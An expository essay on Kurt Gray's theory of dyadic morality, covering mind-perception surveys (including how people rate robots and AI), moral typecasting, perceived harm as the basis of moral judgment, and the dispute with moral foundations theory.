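# Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality and how people judge machines

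## How people perceive minds, agents and patients

Dyadic morality is a theory in moral psychology about how people come to judge an act wrong. In a story from an experiment in Gray and Wegner's *Moral Typecasting* (2009), Jeffrey and Michael are competing for the same promotion. Jeffrey hides a vial of cocaine in Michael's desk, and the company fires Michael. In the theory's terms, Jeffrey is the agent, the one who does the wrong, and Michael is the patient, the one who suffers it.

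Kurt Gray is a social psychologist who began this work at Harvard with Daniel Wegner and continued it at the University of North Carolina. He claims that people judge an act wrong to the degree that they see an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient, as they do in the cocaine story. *The theory of dyadic morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) abbreviates this pattern as A→P. The claim is about how people judge acts and doesn't address which acts are in fact wrong.

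To see an act this way, people need to see one mind that can intend and another that can suffer. Gray's account therefore starts before moral judgment, with what psychologists call mind perception. This means attributing mental capacities to another being or thing, whether or not it has them.

### The mind survey

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) tested whether people perceive minds along a single scale, from less mind to more, as researchers had generally assumed. Their online survey asked about 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Respondents read that Kismet picks up social signals by sight and sound and responds with its gaze, face, posture and babbling.

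Each respondent chose one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, and compared the 13 characters two at a time on a five-point scale. For example, they rated whether the girl was more or less able to feel pain than the chimpanzee. A completed survey covered all 78 possible pairs. Respondents could choose from 18 capacities, and six other surveys asked for personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

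The researchers averaged the answers to give each character one score for each capacity. They then ran a principal components analysis, which finds a few underlying scales that reproduce most of the differences in a large table of scores. The analysis produced two scales, Experience and Agency. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel. Hunger, fear, pain and pleasure belong to it most clearly, followed by rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, intend and exercise self-control, and it also includes morality, memory, emotion recognition, communication and thought. Experience accounted for 88 percent of the variance and Agency for 8 percent.

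Those two percentages, 88 and 8, describe the components before rotation (the eigenvalues, 15.85 and 1.46, each divided by 18 capacities). The researchers then rotated the axes, a routine step that makes the groupings easier to interpret. After rotation, Experience and Agency each account for about 48 percent of the variation, based on the loadings in Gray and colleagues' supplement, so Agency is not a minor dimension. The 88 percent does mean that most of the differences among the characters ran along one line, from hardly any mind to a full one. Thirteen characters are also few data points from which to extract a structure for 18 capacities.

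Adults came out high on both dimensions. The baby had plenty of experience and little agency, much like the animals. God had the opposite profile, with much agency and little experience. Kismet landed very low on experience and in the middle on agency, and the dead woman was low on both. None of this measures Kismet. It records what people made of a photograph and a few lines of description, and different people made different things of them: Republicans attributed less agency to the robot than Democrats did, and strongly religious respondents attributed less to the dog and more to God. (Of 234 such group comparisons 23 were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about 12, so the individual differences deserve some caution.)

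Two of the personal judgments link agency and experience to morality. One question was which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. The answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and only weakly with experience (0.22). Another question was which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). Gray and his co-authors relate these results to a distinction between moral agents and moral patients, which they trace to Aristotle. In their reading, people see characters with more agency as moral agents, who can do right or wrong and so can be held responsible. People see characters with more experience as moral patients, who can suffer wrong and so have rights and a claim to moral concern.

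Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) give everyday examples of this pattern in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*. People protect puppies from harm but do not blame them for injustice, and they readily blame corporations but grant them few rights. The paper adds that people who want courts to try adolescents as adults tend to stress how well adolescents can plan and control themselves. Opponents of animal experiments, by contrast, talk about what the animals feel.

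However, the survey's respondents said only which character they would find it painful to harm. They were not asked about rights, but Gray and Schein (2012), in *Two Minds Vs. Two Philosophies*, later presented the same 0.85 as a correlation with moral rights. Reluctance to hurt a baby is decent evidence that people think the baby has a claim to protection. But a person can hate the thought of hurting something without believing that it has such a claim, and the survey can't distinguish that reluctance from a belief in rights.

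### Two dimensions or three

A more basic worry about the design is that each respondent compared the characters on a single capacity, so no one had to consider whether joy and pain belong together. If the two ended up on the same dimension, that is because the people who rated joy and the people who rated pain put the characters in a similar order.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, reversed the earlier design. In their first study, 405 American adults each judged either a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities. The researchers chose these two because people disagree about what beetles and robots can do, which makes it possible to see which capacities people tend to attribute together.

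The capacities fell into three groups, named body (hunger, pain, tiredness, fear), heart (embarrassment, pride, guilt, but also self-restraint and telling right from wrong) and mind (remembering, seeing, communicating, working toward a goal). In that study, they explained 36, 31 and 18 percent of the variance, respectively. The same structure appeared in three more studies, one of which covered 21 entities from a stapler to an adult human. Agency did not form a single group. Most of its items were split between heart and mind, while free will, oddly, was grouped with hunger and pain.

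Weisman and colleagues also repeated the original 2007 survey with 248 people and again found experience and agency. They suspect that both structures are real, with experience and agency describing how people sort beings, and body, heart and mind describing how people sort mental capacities.

In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (2019), Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, pointed out that several of the original items load almost equally on both dimensions. Consciousness has a loading of 0.71 on Experience and 0.69 on Agency. Agency also combined dissimilar capacities, such as planning, memory and emotion recognition. With a larger and more varied pool of items, Malle repeatedly found three dimensions. Affect covers feelings and bodily states and is close to the old Experience. The old Agency splits into Moral and Mental Regulation, which includes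 holding values, deliberating and choosing, and Reality Interaction, which includes perceiving, learning and communicating. When Malle asked people which capacities they would want a robot to have, their answers formed five dimensions.

Malle's three dimensions roughly match Weisman's, but Malle doubts Weisman's labels because almost half of the strongest "body" items are basic emotions such as fear and calm.

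If Weisman and Malle are right, each moral role no longer matches a single dimension of mind. Responsibility would presumably go with only part of the original agency dimension, the part that involves self-restraint and knowing right from wrong. People could then consider something very good at seeing, remembering and communicating without considering it a fit target for blame. Participants in Weisman's studies viewed robots in about this way. They readily accepted that a robot can see things and sense temperatures, but mostly denied that it has free will or a grasp of right and wrong. The patient role would change too, because pain and humiliation belong to different categories in the body–heart–mind scheme, and people might think a being can feel one but not the other. Weisman and colleagues add that real observers consider more than what the perpetrator did and what the victim felt, such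 as whether the perpetrator is sorry or whether the victim provoked the attack.

Gray's larger theory could accommodate all this fairly easily, because it requires people to see someone who intends and someone who can suffer, and any of these maps allows for both.

The number of dimensions along which people perceive minds is still unsettled, according to *Perceived AGI* (2026), and *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites studies that found one, two and three. Many researchers still use the original two, agency and experience. For *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited passers-by at places such as fairs, shops and a museum and had them rate AI in general on both. The averages on a seven-point scale were 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience, a profile much like Kismet's nineteen years earlier.

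### Moral typecasting

Although an ordinary adult is high on both agency and experience, Gray and Wegner argued that the more people see someone as a moral agent, such as a wrongdoer or a hero, the less they see that person as a moral patient, someone who can be hurt, and vice versa. They called this moral typecasting. They reasoned that in a theft or a rescue, one person acts and another is acted upon, and that observers carry these roles over into unrelated situations.

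In one of their experiments, 50 people read about a company whose new chief executive plans to scrap its environmental policies. Jeffrey walks out of a meeting in protest, and Michael follows him. Later, scalding coffee spills on both men in a restaurant. Participants rated who deserved more praise for the walkout and who felt more pain from the coffee, on a scale from 1 (definitely Michael) through 4 (can't decide) to 7 (definitely Jeffrey). The average was 6.28 for praise, strongly favoring Jeffrey, and 3.16 for pain, so people tended to think that Jeffrey, who had led the protest, felt less pain than Michael.

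People also judge villains to be less sensitive to pain, though the effect is weaker. When Jeffrey instead led a push for more pollution, the average on the pain question was 3.64. This counts against one simple explanation, that people attribute more pain to those who deserve it, because they would then have judged the worse man to feel more pain. The effects were smaller still in the cocaine story. Readers judged that Michael would feel more pain than Jeffrey from a scraped hand, and would deserve less blame if each of them short-changed a waitress, but both averages were only about a quarter of a point from the midpoint.

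Gray and Wegner also asked 82 people to divide imaginary pills between pairs of targets. Half the participants divided pills that would cause brief pain, and the other half divided pills that would cause brief pleasure. Participants gave Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama more pain and less pleasure than they gave a schoolteacher and a radiology technician. "With all he's done, I figure he can take the pain," one participant said of the Dalai Lama. But the instructions reminded participants that some people may be more sensitive than others, which pointed them toward dividing the pills by sensitivity.

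Typecasting seems to conflict with the mind survey, where agency and experience were independent dimensions. Gray and Wegner answer that the same map can be rotated by 45 degrees, so that one axis shows how much mind a being has overall and the other shows whether that mind leans toward agency or experience. Typecasting happens along the second axis. This removes the contradiction, but it only redescribes the survey, so the evidence for typecasting has to come from the experiments.

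In *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting*, the philosopher Adam Arico (2012) argues that a definition of morality built on agent and patient is too narrow for both morality and its psychology, and that the differences in the experiments arguably come from other features of the characters. This could explain the coffee story, since a man who is the first to defy his boss sounds tough, and tough people may seem to mind hot coffee less.

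Gray and Wegner had tried to rule out something like this. In another experiment, Jeffrey talked Michael into either booking certain flights or leaving a restaurant without paying. Participants rated his actions as about equally intentional in both versions, but only the Jeffrey who avoided the bill seemed to feel less pain than Michael when both men tripped (an average rating of 3.47, against 4.09 in the flight version). This result helps but is hardly decisive, because leaving without paying also takes more nerve than booking a flight.

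Later evidence challenges the half of the claim about wrongdoers. Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016) ran six studies in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*. In the first, 60 American adults read about a man who mugs people, works in retail, or spends his nights giving people food and shelter, then rated him on agency items from the 2007 survey. Across the six studies, participants attributed less agency to harmful agents than to neutral or kind ones, whereas typecasting implies that they would attribute more agency to harmful agents than to neutral ones.

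The clash arises partly because Gray and Wegner had mostly measured blame, praise and intention, while Khamitov and colleagues measured capacities such as planning. Someone can hold a mugger entirely to blame and still think him bad at planning his life. But then "agency" doesn't mean quite the same thing in typecasting as it does in the mind survey, and Gray moves between the two meanings rather freely.

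FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists one successful replication, from a large multi-laboratory project. The effect was slightly larger than the original, at 0.95 standard deviations compared with 0.80. The laboratories confirmed that people hold an adult more responsible for harming a baby than a baby for harming an adult, which few would have doubted. They did not test the more surprising claim that good deeds make a person look less sensitive to pain.

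### The view Gray argues against

The main rival to Gray's theory is moral foundations theory, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues argue that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns. Klein and colleagues (2018) studied it in *Many Labs 2* with a questionnaire that covers five concerns: harm, fairness, the in-group (or loyalty), authority and purity. On this view, someone can condemn flag burning out of loyalty alone, with no victim in mind. If that person then talks about who gets hurt, they are offering a convenient justification after the fact, according to The Psychologist's summary of Haidt's position. Gray holds that the perceived victim was part of the judgment from the start.

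## Gray's view: wrongness as perceived harm

Whether that claim holds depends on what counts as harm. If harm meant only physical injury or visible distress, Gray would be wrong, because people condemn many acts that involve neither. He and his co-authors use a definition that is narrower than this in some ways and wider in others.

### What counts as harm

Gray's sense of harm is narrower than the ordinary one because it requires an intentional agent, so a landslide that kills a hiker doesn't qualify. Suppose a town near a closed mine finds arsenic in its water. If the arsenic comes from the local rock, the townspeople are ill but nobody has harmed them in Gray's sense. If the mining company knowingly dumped it, the same illness counts as harm, because an agent (the company) has made patients (the townspeople) suffer (A→P).

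Gray's concept of harm is broad because people only have to perceive an agent, a patient and damage. Observers can't look inside another mind to check for intention or pain, and they seldom see causes directly in human affairs, so they judge by what they believe is there. The anthropologist Richard Shweder found that Brahmans in India thought it a grave wrong for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral. They believed that the son had a duty to cleanse his father's "death pollution" by keeping to vegetarian food, and that eating chicken would condemn the father's soul to suffer. Someone who doesn't believe in souls may see no victim. On Gray's account, the Brahmans condemn the act because they perceive one, whether or not the dead can suffer.

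Gray also thinks people perceive harm intuitively. Gray and colleagues compare this to standing on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, where a visitor can know that she is safe and still be terrified. Similarly, someone may agree on reflection that an act hurts nobody and still feel that it does. Harm also comes in degrees. At one end of Gray's scale is a chief executive hitting a two-year-old across the face, and near the other is a one-year-old squashing an ant. Most of what people argue about lies in between, so Gray wants researchers to ask how harmful an act seems, and not only whether it is harmful.

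Because these parts vary so much, one template can produce many moralities. In Gray's made-up example, if the world's cultures recognized five kinds of agent (such as gods, adults and groups), 20 kinds of damaging act (such as hitting, insulting and defiling) and 15 kinds of patient (such as children, animals, souls and the social order), there would be 5 × 20 × 15 = 1,500 varieties of wrong. The actual number of combinations would be smaller because the parts aren't fully independent. Defiling, for example, goes more naturally with souls than with most other patients.

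Once the social order can be a victim, one can redescribe almost any objection to disobedience as a concern about harm, and the theory risks becoming true by definition. Gray avoids this by treating perceived harm as something to measure. Researchers can ask people whether they see a victim, preferably before they have had time to think, and check whether the answers correlate with their moral judgments.

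### From essence to ingredient

In 2012 Gray and colleagues proposed a bolder version of the theory, in which people understand all moral transgressions in terms of one person's intention and another's pain. Many commentators objected that the evidence didn't support so broad a claim. By 2018 Gray, now working with the psychologist Chelsea Schein, had conceded the point and proposed instead that an act seems immoral when it breaks a norm, arouses negative feeling and seems harmful.

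Giving a stranger a million dollars breaks a norm, or at least defies expectation, but nobody minds. Spitting into one's own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts people, yet it doesn't feel as wrong as a moral offense because, according to Gray, it has no victim.

The revision is smaller than it sounds, because the 2012 paper already described immoral acts as norm violations that fit the template. It gave the example of a child who wears pajamas to school, who breaks a norm and probably feels terrible but has done nothing immoral. The bigger change is that Gray now claims less. He presents the link between harm and wrongness as a strong statistical tendency with rare exceptions, and he allows norms and emotions such as disgust to intensify condemnation once people see an act as a moral matter. The later version can therefore accommodate a clear case of people condemning an act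 in which they saw no victim, which would have been a serious problem for the 2012 version.

### Dyadic comparison

People see a robin as a better example of a bird than an ostrich, and they think of a dog before a platypus when trying to name a mammal. Psychologists explain this by supposing that people hold a prototype of each category and compare new examples with it. Gray thinks people judge wrongness the same way, by comparing an act with the template A→P, a process he calls dyadic comparison. If he is right, acts that fit the template better should seem worse, take less time to condemn and come to mind sooner.

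In 2015 Gray's group tested the prediction about time by having people classify 60 acts quickly. Participants took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder and rape as harmful, 700 for adultery and abuse, 800 for prostitution and lying, and 850 for disrespect and gossip. Their times for classifying the acts as immoral followed a similar pattern, which held after the researchers controlled for how unpleasant the acts were.

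Participants also answered questions about harm at least as fast as questions about immorality. This counts against the view that people come up with harm afterward as a justification, but it doesn't show that they perceived harm first. They might answer both questions quickly for some other reason, such as having heard people condemn murder far more often than gossip.

The group also asked 100 people online to write down the first morally wrong act that came to mind. More than 90 percent of the answers fit the template, among liberals and conservatives alike. The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as harm. In a similar study that Gray and colleagues reported in 2012, 51 percent of about 100 people named killing, rape or intentionally hurting someone. A further 19 percent named stealing, 10 percent cheating or lying, and 7 percent adultery. Direct harm was still the most common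 answer by a wide margin. But raising the share from half to nine-tenths requires counting acts like adultery as harms, and a follower of Haidt could equally classify adultery as a violation of loyalty.

These studies show that harm and wrongness go together. To test whether harm causes condemnation, Hester, Payne and Gray used nonsense verbs. Participants read sentences such as "John gished Mary" and judged them under time pressure. Because "gish" means nothing, any condemnation has to come from the rest of the sentence. Participants condemned John more when he gished Mary than when he simply gished, more when he did it intentionally than when he did it accidentally, and more when Mary cried than when she laughed. Over 80 percent of people judge acts of this kind immoral when a man intentionally does them to a little girl and she cries.

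This is good evidence that an intention and a suffering patient are enough to make people condemn an act they know nothing else about. But moral foundations theorists agree on this point, since harm is one of their foundations. The experiments can't rule out that people also condemn acts for other reasons.

Another of the 2015 studies tested a point that the two camps do dispute. Participants sorted words on a computer, including names of impure acts (incest, bestiality, prostitution), so that the researchers could measure whether people associated those acts more closely with harm or with disloyalty. The more strongly people moralized impurity, the more they associated it with harm rather than disloyalty, whatever their politics. But disloyalty is a weak comparison, because Haidt claims that incest offends against purity, and the study didn't compare harm with purity.

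The group also asked people to choose the more immoral of two acts, such as burning the national flag in private or signing a secret pledge to hire only people of one's own race. Conservatives tended to find the disloyal acts more wrong, and they also saw more harm in them. Gray concludes that liberals and conservatives have the same moral psychology but disagree about who gets hurt. But conservatives might also see harm in burning a flag because they already think it is wrong. Gray accepts that this happens, and it is the other half of his theory.

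### Dyadic completion

Gray and colleagues explain this half with the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three Pac-Man shapes that face one another. Viewers see a triangle between them, although nobody drew one. The researchers argue that people who see part of the moral template fill in the rest in the same way, which Gray calls dyadic completion. The missing part can be the causal link, the agent or the patient.

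Gray supports the causal link with an older experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke. In the scenario, a driver hurrying home runs a stop sign and is in a crash. Participants held him more responsible for causing it when he was rushing to hide cocaine than when he was rushing to hide an anniversary present. The cocaine makes him look like a wrongdoer, and people see a stronger causal link between him and the victim. This result fits completion, but it also fits the simpler idea that people look for reasons to blame someone they dislike.

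People tend to find a culprit for suffering even when there is none. One medieval court tried and hanged a pig found next to a dead child. In 2010 Gray and Wegner proposed that people often hold God responsible. They found that more people believed strongly in God in American states with worse scores on a public health index. This is weak support on its own, because states differ in much besides health, including their religious history, and a comparison of states can't show that suffering led any particular person to believe. An experiment by Carey Morewedge is narrower but tests the claim more directly. People who received an unfair share of money in an economic game were more likely to suspect that an intentional agent was behind it.

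Gray and Haidt disagree about acts that researchers wrote to be harmless, and so to have no patient. In 2014 Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward had people rate the immorality and harmfulness of plainly harmful acts such as murder, plainly innocent ones such as taking the bus, and offensive but supposedly victimless ones such as rubbing feces on a Bible. Half the participants had ample time and instructions to think carefully, while the other half had to answer quickly and intuitively. The hurried group saw more harm. If people reasoned their way to a victim to defend a judgment they had already made, the group with more time should have seen more.

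In a further experiment, participants considered acts such as necrophilia and desecrating a Bible, then looked at pictures of children. They rated the children's faces as showing more suffering but not more boredom, so the acts had not simply made them see everything more negatively. Similarly, people who had just read about flag burning, or about sex with a store-bought chicken, thought that unrelated injuries would hurt more, but they did not find Chinese characters more unpleasant. Intention can even affect the pain people feel themselves. In an earlier study, Gray and Wegner gave participants electric shocks of identical voltage, and the shocks hurt more when someone administered them on purpose.

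The result with the time limit supports Gray's view most. The children in the pictures had nothing to do with the Bible or the corpse, so the result with the pictures shows only that thinking about a wrong brings suffering to mind, not that people see a victim of that wrong. Even the hurried participants may have condemned the act first and perceived harm a moment later. That would still count against slow, deliberate rationalization, but perceived harm would not be the source of the judgment.

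### The dyadic loop

If perceiving harm makes people see an act as wrong, and seeing it as wrong makes them perceive harm, each impression should strengthen the other. Gray calls this the dyadic loop. Rottman, Young and Kelemen studied both effects in seven-year-olds, using practices the children had no opinion about yet, such as people covering their heads with sticks. Children who heard that a practice was harmful judged it immoral, and still did three months later. Those who heard it was "just wrong" came to associate it with harm.

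The second result fits the loop, but it also means that children can learn that an act is wrong because an adult says so, without hearing of any victim. Gray accepts this. He predicts that the act will keep seeming intuitively wrong to the child only to the extent that the child comes to connect it with harm.

Schein and Gray (2016), in *Moralization and Harmification*, trace the loop in a sheltered person who sees a pornographic magazine for the first time. The steps are easier to follow with some notation from Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*. Varshney, a researcher at IBM, writes the theory as equations so that AI systems can compute with it, and offers no new evidence that it is true. In the simplest form,

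W = A × P × H

where W is how wrong the act seems, A how intentional the agent seems, P how vulnerable the patient seems, and H how clearly the act seems to cause damage. Because the terms multiply, wrongness is zero if any of them is zero, and this is why nobody thinks it immoral to damage a rock.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the woman is sure the publishers know what they are doing (A = 0.8), has a faint sense that someone in the pictures might be vulnerable (P = 0.2), and has a vague idea of how the magazine could hurt them (H = 0.3). Dyadic comparison then gives W = 0.048, a very weak moral judgment. But because the magazine now seems slightly wrong to her, completion leads her to see people who might be getting hurt: the models, men who become addicted, their wives. If P rises to 0.8 and H to 0.6, W becomes 0.384, eight times as large, and the stronger judgment prompts her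 to look for still more harm. Schein and Gray take the end point of this process from a real opponent of pornography, who warned that addicted men "may molest their own daughters."

If she had sensed no harm at all at the start, P and W would both have been zero, and pornography would have remained a matter of taste for her. As Gray stresses, real minds don't update the two impressions in turn like this. The impressions would adjust to each other more or less at once.

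Varshney's full equation is W = k(A × P × H)^α. The exponent α stands for how readily a community takes offense, and k for the kind of act, with higher values for acts that break a sacred taboo. This allows for Gray's concession that norms and emotions can intensify a judgment. It also means that two acts with the same perceived harm can differ in wrongness because one is taboo, and a moral foundations theorist could argue that k represents purity.

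The loop between perceived harm and perceived wrongness can level off, although Schein and Gray call it relentless. In a simple linear model, each unit of perceived wrongness adds *a* units of perceived harm, and each unit of perceived harm adds *b* units of perceived wrongness. A first impression of harm, *h*, then settles at *h*/(1 − *ab*) if *ab* is below 1. If *ab* is 0.5, the impression doubles. If *ab* is 1 or more, it keeps growing. Schein and Gray don't estimate either number, but ordinary life suggests that the loop usually levels off, since most people who think gossip is a little wrong never come to rank it with assault. Even a loop that levels off would help explain polarization, because with *ab* at 0.5, two people who start slightly apart end up twice as far apart.

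The loop can also run in reverse. People may come to see a competing harm as greater. Supporters of same-sex marriage drew attention to how prohibiting it harmed gay people, and Justice Kennedy's 2015 opinion for the Supreme Court spoke of harm to the children of same-sex couples. People may also give up the beliefs that made an act seem harmful. According to Gray, the ancient world tolerated masturbation and sometimes celebrated it. In the early 1700s an anonymous pamphlet, *Onania*, set off a moral panic by calling it a "heinous sin" with "frightful consequences". Opponents held that it tarnished the soul and caused disease. People who no longer believe in the soul or in the diseases see far fewer victims and feel much less outrage. But these histories only show perceived harm and condemnation rising and falling together, and they would look much the same if the condemnation had changed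 first.

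## The case for several moral concerns, and where the two sides part

Haidt and his colleagues have long argued with Gray, but they accept parts of his account. In an essay on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto agree that harm is the most common moral concern, certainly in Western cultures, and that people fill in missing victims and villains. They also concede that their earlier writing sometimes made all the foundations sound equally important in everyday life. They still disagree with Gray's claim that harm is the only basic moral concern, and see it as the biggest of several.

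### The pluralists' case

In their view, the human mind comes with a "first draft" of morality, which each culture then revises. The draft makes five or more kinds of social concern likely to become moral ones as children grow up. A child could therefore come to feel that betraying the group is wrong without first working out whom the betrayal hurts.

Moral foundations theory doesn't require the foundations to operate separately, and one act can violate several of them. Gray tends to describe the theory as a set of completely separate modules, which would be refuted if people perceived harm in an impure act. Haidt, Graham and Ditto reply that they never held that version of the theory.

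The best examples of condemnation without a victim come from Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012), in *Is Anything Sacred Anymore?*, a commentary on Gray's bolder 2012 paper. One of the three had worn a gold necklace for 25 years, a gift from a mother who had since died. It might fetch $200, but its owner found the thought of selling it for even ten or twenty times as much morally revolting. They find the same attitude in politics. In 2012 the Obama administration required church-affiliated universities and hospitals to offer health insurance that covered contraception, then shifted the whole cost to the insurers. Nobody had to use contraception and the institutions paid nothing for it, yet many Catholics and conservatives were outraged. On the other side of politics, supporters of same-sex marriage in California fought hard over the word "marriage", although state law had given domestic partners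 the same rights for years. Ditto and colleagues think that people in both disputes were defending something sacred.

They also point out that people sometimes prefer the more harmful option. For example, many people think it is wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five workmen. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gray's theory isn't based on the number of deaths. Pushing the man involves an obvious agent and victim with a direct link between them, so it fits the template much better than letting the train continue.

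Experiments on how people weigh different wrongs are harder for Gray's theory to explain. Rottman and Young (2019) found that judgments of violence and maltreatment depend heavily on how much occurred and how often, while judgments of sacrilege and deviant sex depend on this much less. If both kinds of judgment came from one estimate of harm, the amount should matter in both. Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017), in *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, found that judgments of impure acts depend relatively more on the damage wrongdoers do to themselves than judgments of harmful acts do.

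Gray attributes such differences to the stories used in the studies. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement* (2015), a post on the same SPSP blog, Schein and Gray argue that researchers have compared murder with things like masturbating with a dead chicken, which is weirder and less serious. When Gray and a colleague used more ordinary examples of impurity, differences of this kind disappeared. This criticism of the older studies is fair, but the work came out before Dungan's experiments and Rottman and Young's, so it can't by itself explain their results.

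### Whether the theory can fail a test

John Boehner, then Speaker of the House, said that the contraception rule "harms some of our nation's most vital institutions". Gray could count those institutions as the patient, but Ditto and colleagues see little value in stretching "harm" to cover damage to spirits, institutions and traditions. They also ask why hunger and thirst don't count as signs of possible suffering if disgust does.

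Haidt, Graham and Ditto argue that Gray claims in the introductions to his papers that people understand all morality through harm, but tests in his experiments only whether harm is "central", meaning more frequent, important or accessible than other concerns. They compare the theory to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran differently during emissions tests. They do not dispute that harm is central in this sense, and say that they have been reporting something like it since 1993.

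Gray answers that participants, not researchers, decide what is harmful. He also argues that "purity" is itself vague. DiMaggio, Gray and Kachanoff (2023), in *Purity is still a problem*, count at least nine meanings of "purity violation" in the literature, from disrespecting God to touching feces. They propose treating all of these as abstract harms, acts that some people believe lead indirectly to suffering. For example, one person who catches as many fish as possible may do little damage, but everyone doing so would harm the ocean. The nine meanings are a problem for anyone who thinks purity is a single foundation. But including abstract harm makes "harm" even broader, and critics had already objected that it was too broad.

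Schein and Gray say their theory would be refuted if researchers showed that, after controlling for norms and negative feeling, intuitive perceptions of harm have no causal link to intuitive judgments of immorality. The theory could fail this test, and the nonsense-verb experiments suggest that it passes. But moral foundations theory passes too, because the test is only whether harm is *a* cause of condemnation, and both sides already think it is.

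The same paper also claims that no moral mechanism works independently of harm. To test this, researchers would have to hold perceived harm constant, vary something else such as disloyalty, and see whether condemnation changes. Both sides would also need to agree beforehand on which questions measure harm.

Gray might not give up the theory even then. In *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* (2022), Gray, Jennifer MacCormack and colleagues write that the theory would remain tenable if perceived harm predicted 99 percent of morality, just as people still say that birds fly even though penguins don't. This is reasonable for a rule of thumb, but the pluralists are asking what produces the exceptions. If many of the exceptions had the same cause, such as loyalty, then harm would not be the whole mechanism, however rare those exceptions were.

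### Whether harmless wrongs exist

The most famous candidate for a harmless wrong is the story of Mark and Julie, a brother and sister who have consensual sex, apparently with no bad consequences. Haidt and colleagues used it in an unpublished study from 2000. According to Gray and colleagues, participants generally called the act immoral and, when asked why, talked about deformed children and ruined relationships. The experimenters rejected these answers because they had written the story to rule out such harms. Participants then couldn't give a reason but still condemned the act. Haidt named this moral dumbfounding and concluded that the judgment came from a feeling and that people cited harm afterward as an excuse.

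Edward Royzman and colleagues re-examined the Mark and Julie scenario in 2015 and found that participants did not accept that the act was harmless. Gray thinks this removes the puzzle. Participants who don't believe the experimenter aren't dumbfounded, and their disbelief is sensible, since incest nearly always does harm in real life.

But participants might see harm *because* they already condemn the act. An experiment by Ditto's group shows how this can happen. Some participants read an essay arguing that the death penalty is inherently wrong, and others read one arguing that it is the only just response to murder. Neither essay mentioned consequences, but changing readers' moral views also changed their beliefs about harm. Readers of the first essay ended up less confident than the others that the death penalty deters crime, and gave higher estimates of the chance of wrongful executions.

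Gray can hardly object, because his own idea of dyadic completion predicts that people who condemn incest will see it as harmful, whether their condemnation began with harm, disgust or an old taboo. A correlation between perceived harm and condemnation, however strong, therefore can't show which of the two theories is right.

Schein, Ritter and Gray (2016), in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, report three studies in which the link between disgust and condemnation shrank, and in many cases vanished, once they controlled for perceived harm. This fits the view that disgust makes people see harm, and that seeing harm makes them condemn. But the link could also weaken if disgust made people condemn and they then saw harm, because ratings of harm would still carry much of the same information as ratings of wrongness.

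Gray relies on his finding that hurried participants see more harm. Joshua Rottman and colleagues, however, had found that concerns about purity predicted how strongly Americans condemned suicide, while perceived harm did not. Gray objected that they had excluded the fastest respondents, who answer most intuitively and so should be most likely to perceive harm. Rottman (2014) replied that response time was unrelated to perceived harm, citing a correlation of 0.01 in the first study.

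A better experiment would convince some participants that a taboo act is harmless, check that they believe it, and then see whether they still condemn it. Schein and Gray expect that people who give up one supposed harm will often find another, because dyadic completion leads them to infer a new victim. The experimenter would therefore have to ask about harm again at the end. If participants then sincerely reported no victim and condemned the act as strongly as before, that would be a serious problem for Gray's theory.

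### Whether anything besides harm counts

Many people think it acceptable for boxers to hurt each other, courts to jail criminals and laboratories to give animals painful tests. In *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?* (2019), Jared Piazza, Paulo Sousa and colleagues argue that pain becomes wrong when it is unjust. They think earlier studies missed this because words such as "harmful" and "cruel" already suggest injustice.

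So they measured harm and injustice separately. Harm meant that an act caused pain or reduced someone's well-being, and injustice meant that it was unjust, unfair, selfish or dishonest. Participants also rated whether the act was impure or nauseating, disrespectful to authority, or disloyal. When Americans recalled a real wrong they had recently seen or heard about, injustice best predicted how wrong they judged it (a standardized coefficient of 0.48), followed by harm (0.29), and the other ratings added little.

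Incest and flag burning are rare in real life, so the researchers then asked three larger samples to rate ten invented wrongs, two for each of Haidt's five foundations. The table shows how many points the wrongness rating rose, on a seven-point scale, for each one-point increase in another rating, with the remaining ratings held constant.

| Sample in Piazza and colleagues | Injustice | Impurity | Harm | Disrespect for authority |
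|---|---|---|---|---|
| 206 Americans, asked what was "wrong" | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 251 Americans, asked what was "morally wrong" | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 414 Greek students, asked what was "wrong" | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The American figures for authority are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and disloyalty did not reliably contribute in any sample. Harm mattered in every sample, but less than injustice or impurity. Piazza concludes that morality rests on several concerns, but doubts that they are Haidt's five, because some of those foundations explained little or nothing on their own.

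Gray has some good replies. His definition of harm requires an intentional agent, which Piazza's questions about pain and well-being leave out. Calling someone selfish or dishonest says something about the agent, so part of what Piazza counts as injustice may belong to Gray's template. "Unjust" is also nearly a synonym for "wrong", so ratings of the two would be expected to match closely. The impurity result is harder for Gray to explain. It held after the researchers accounted for harm and injustice, and impurity ratings even helped to predict how wrong people thought it was to kick a dog. Gray could attribute this to disgust, since the 2018 theory lets negative feeling strengthen a judgment, but then something besides harm contributes to the judgment.

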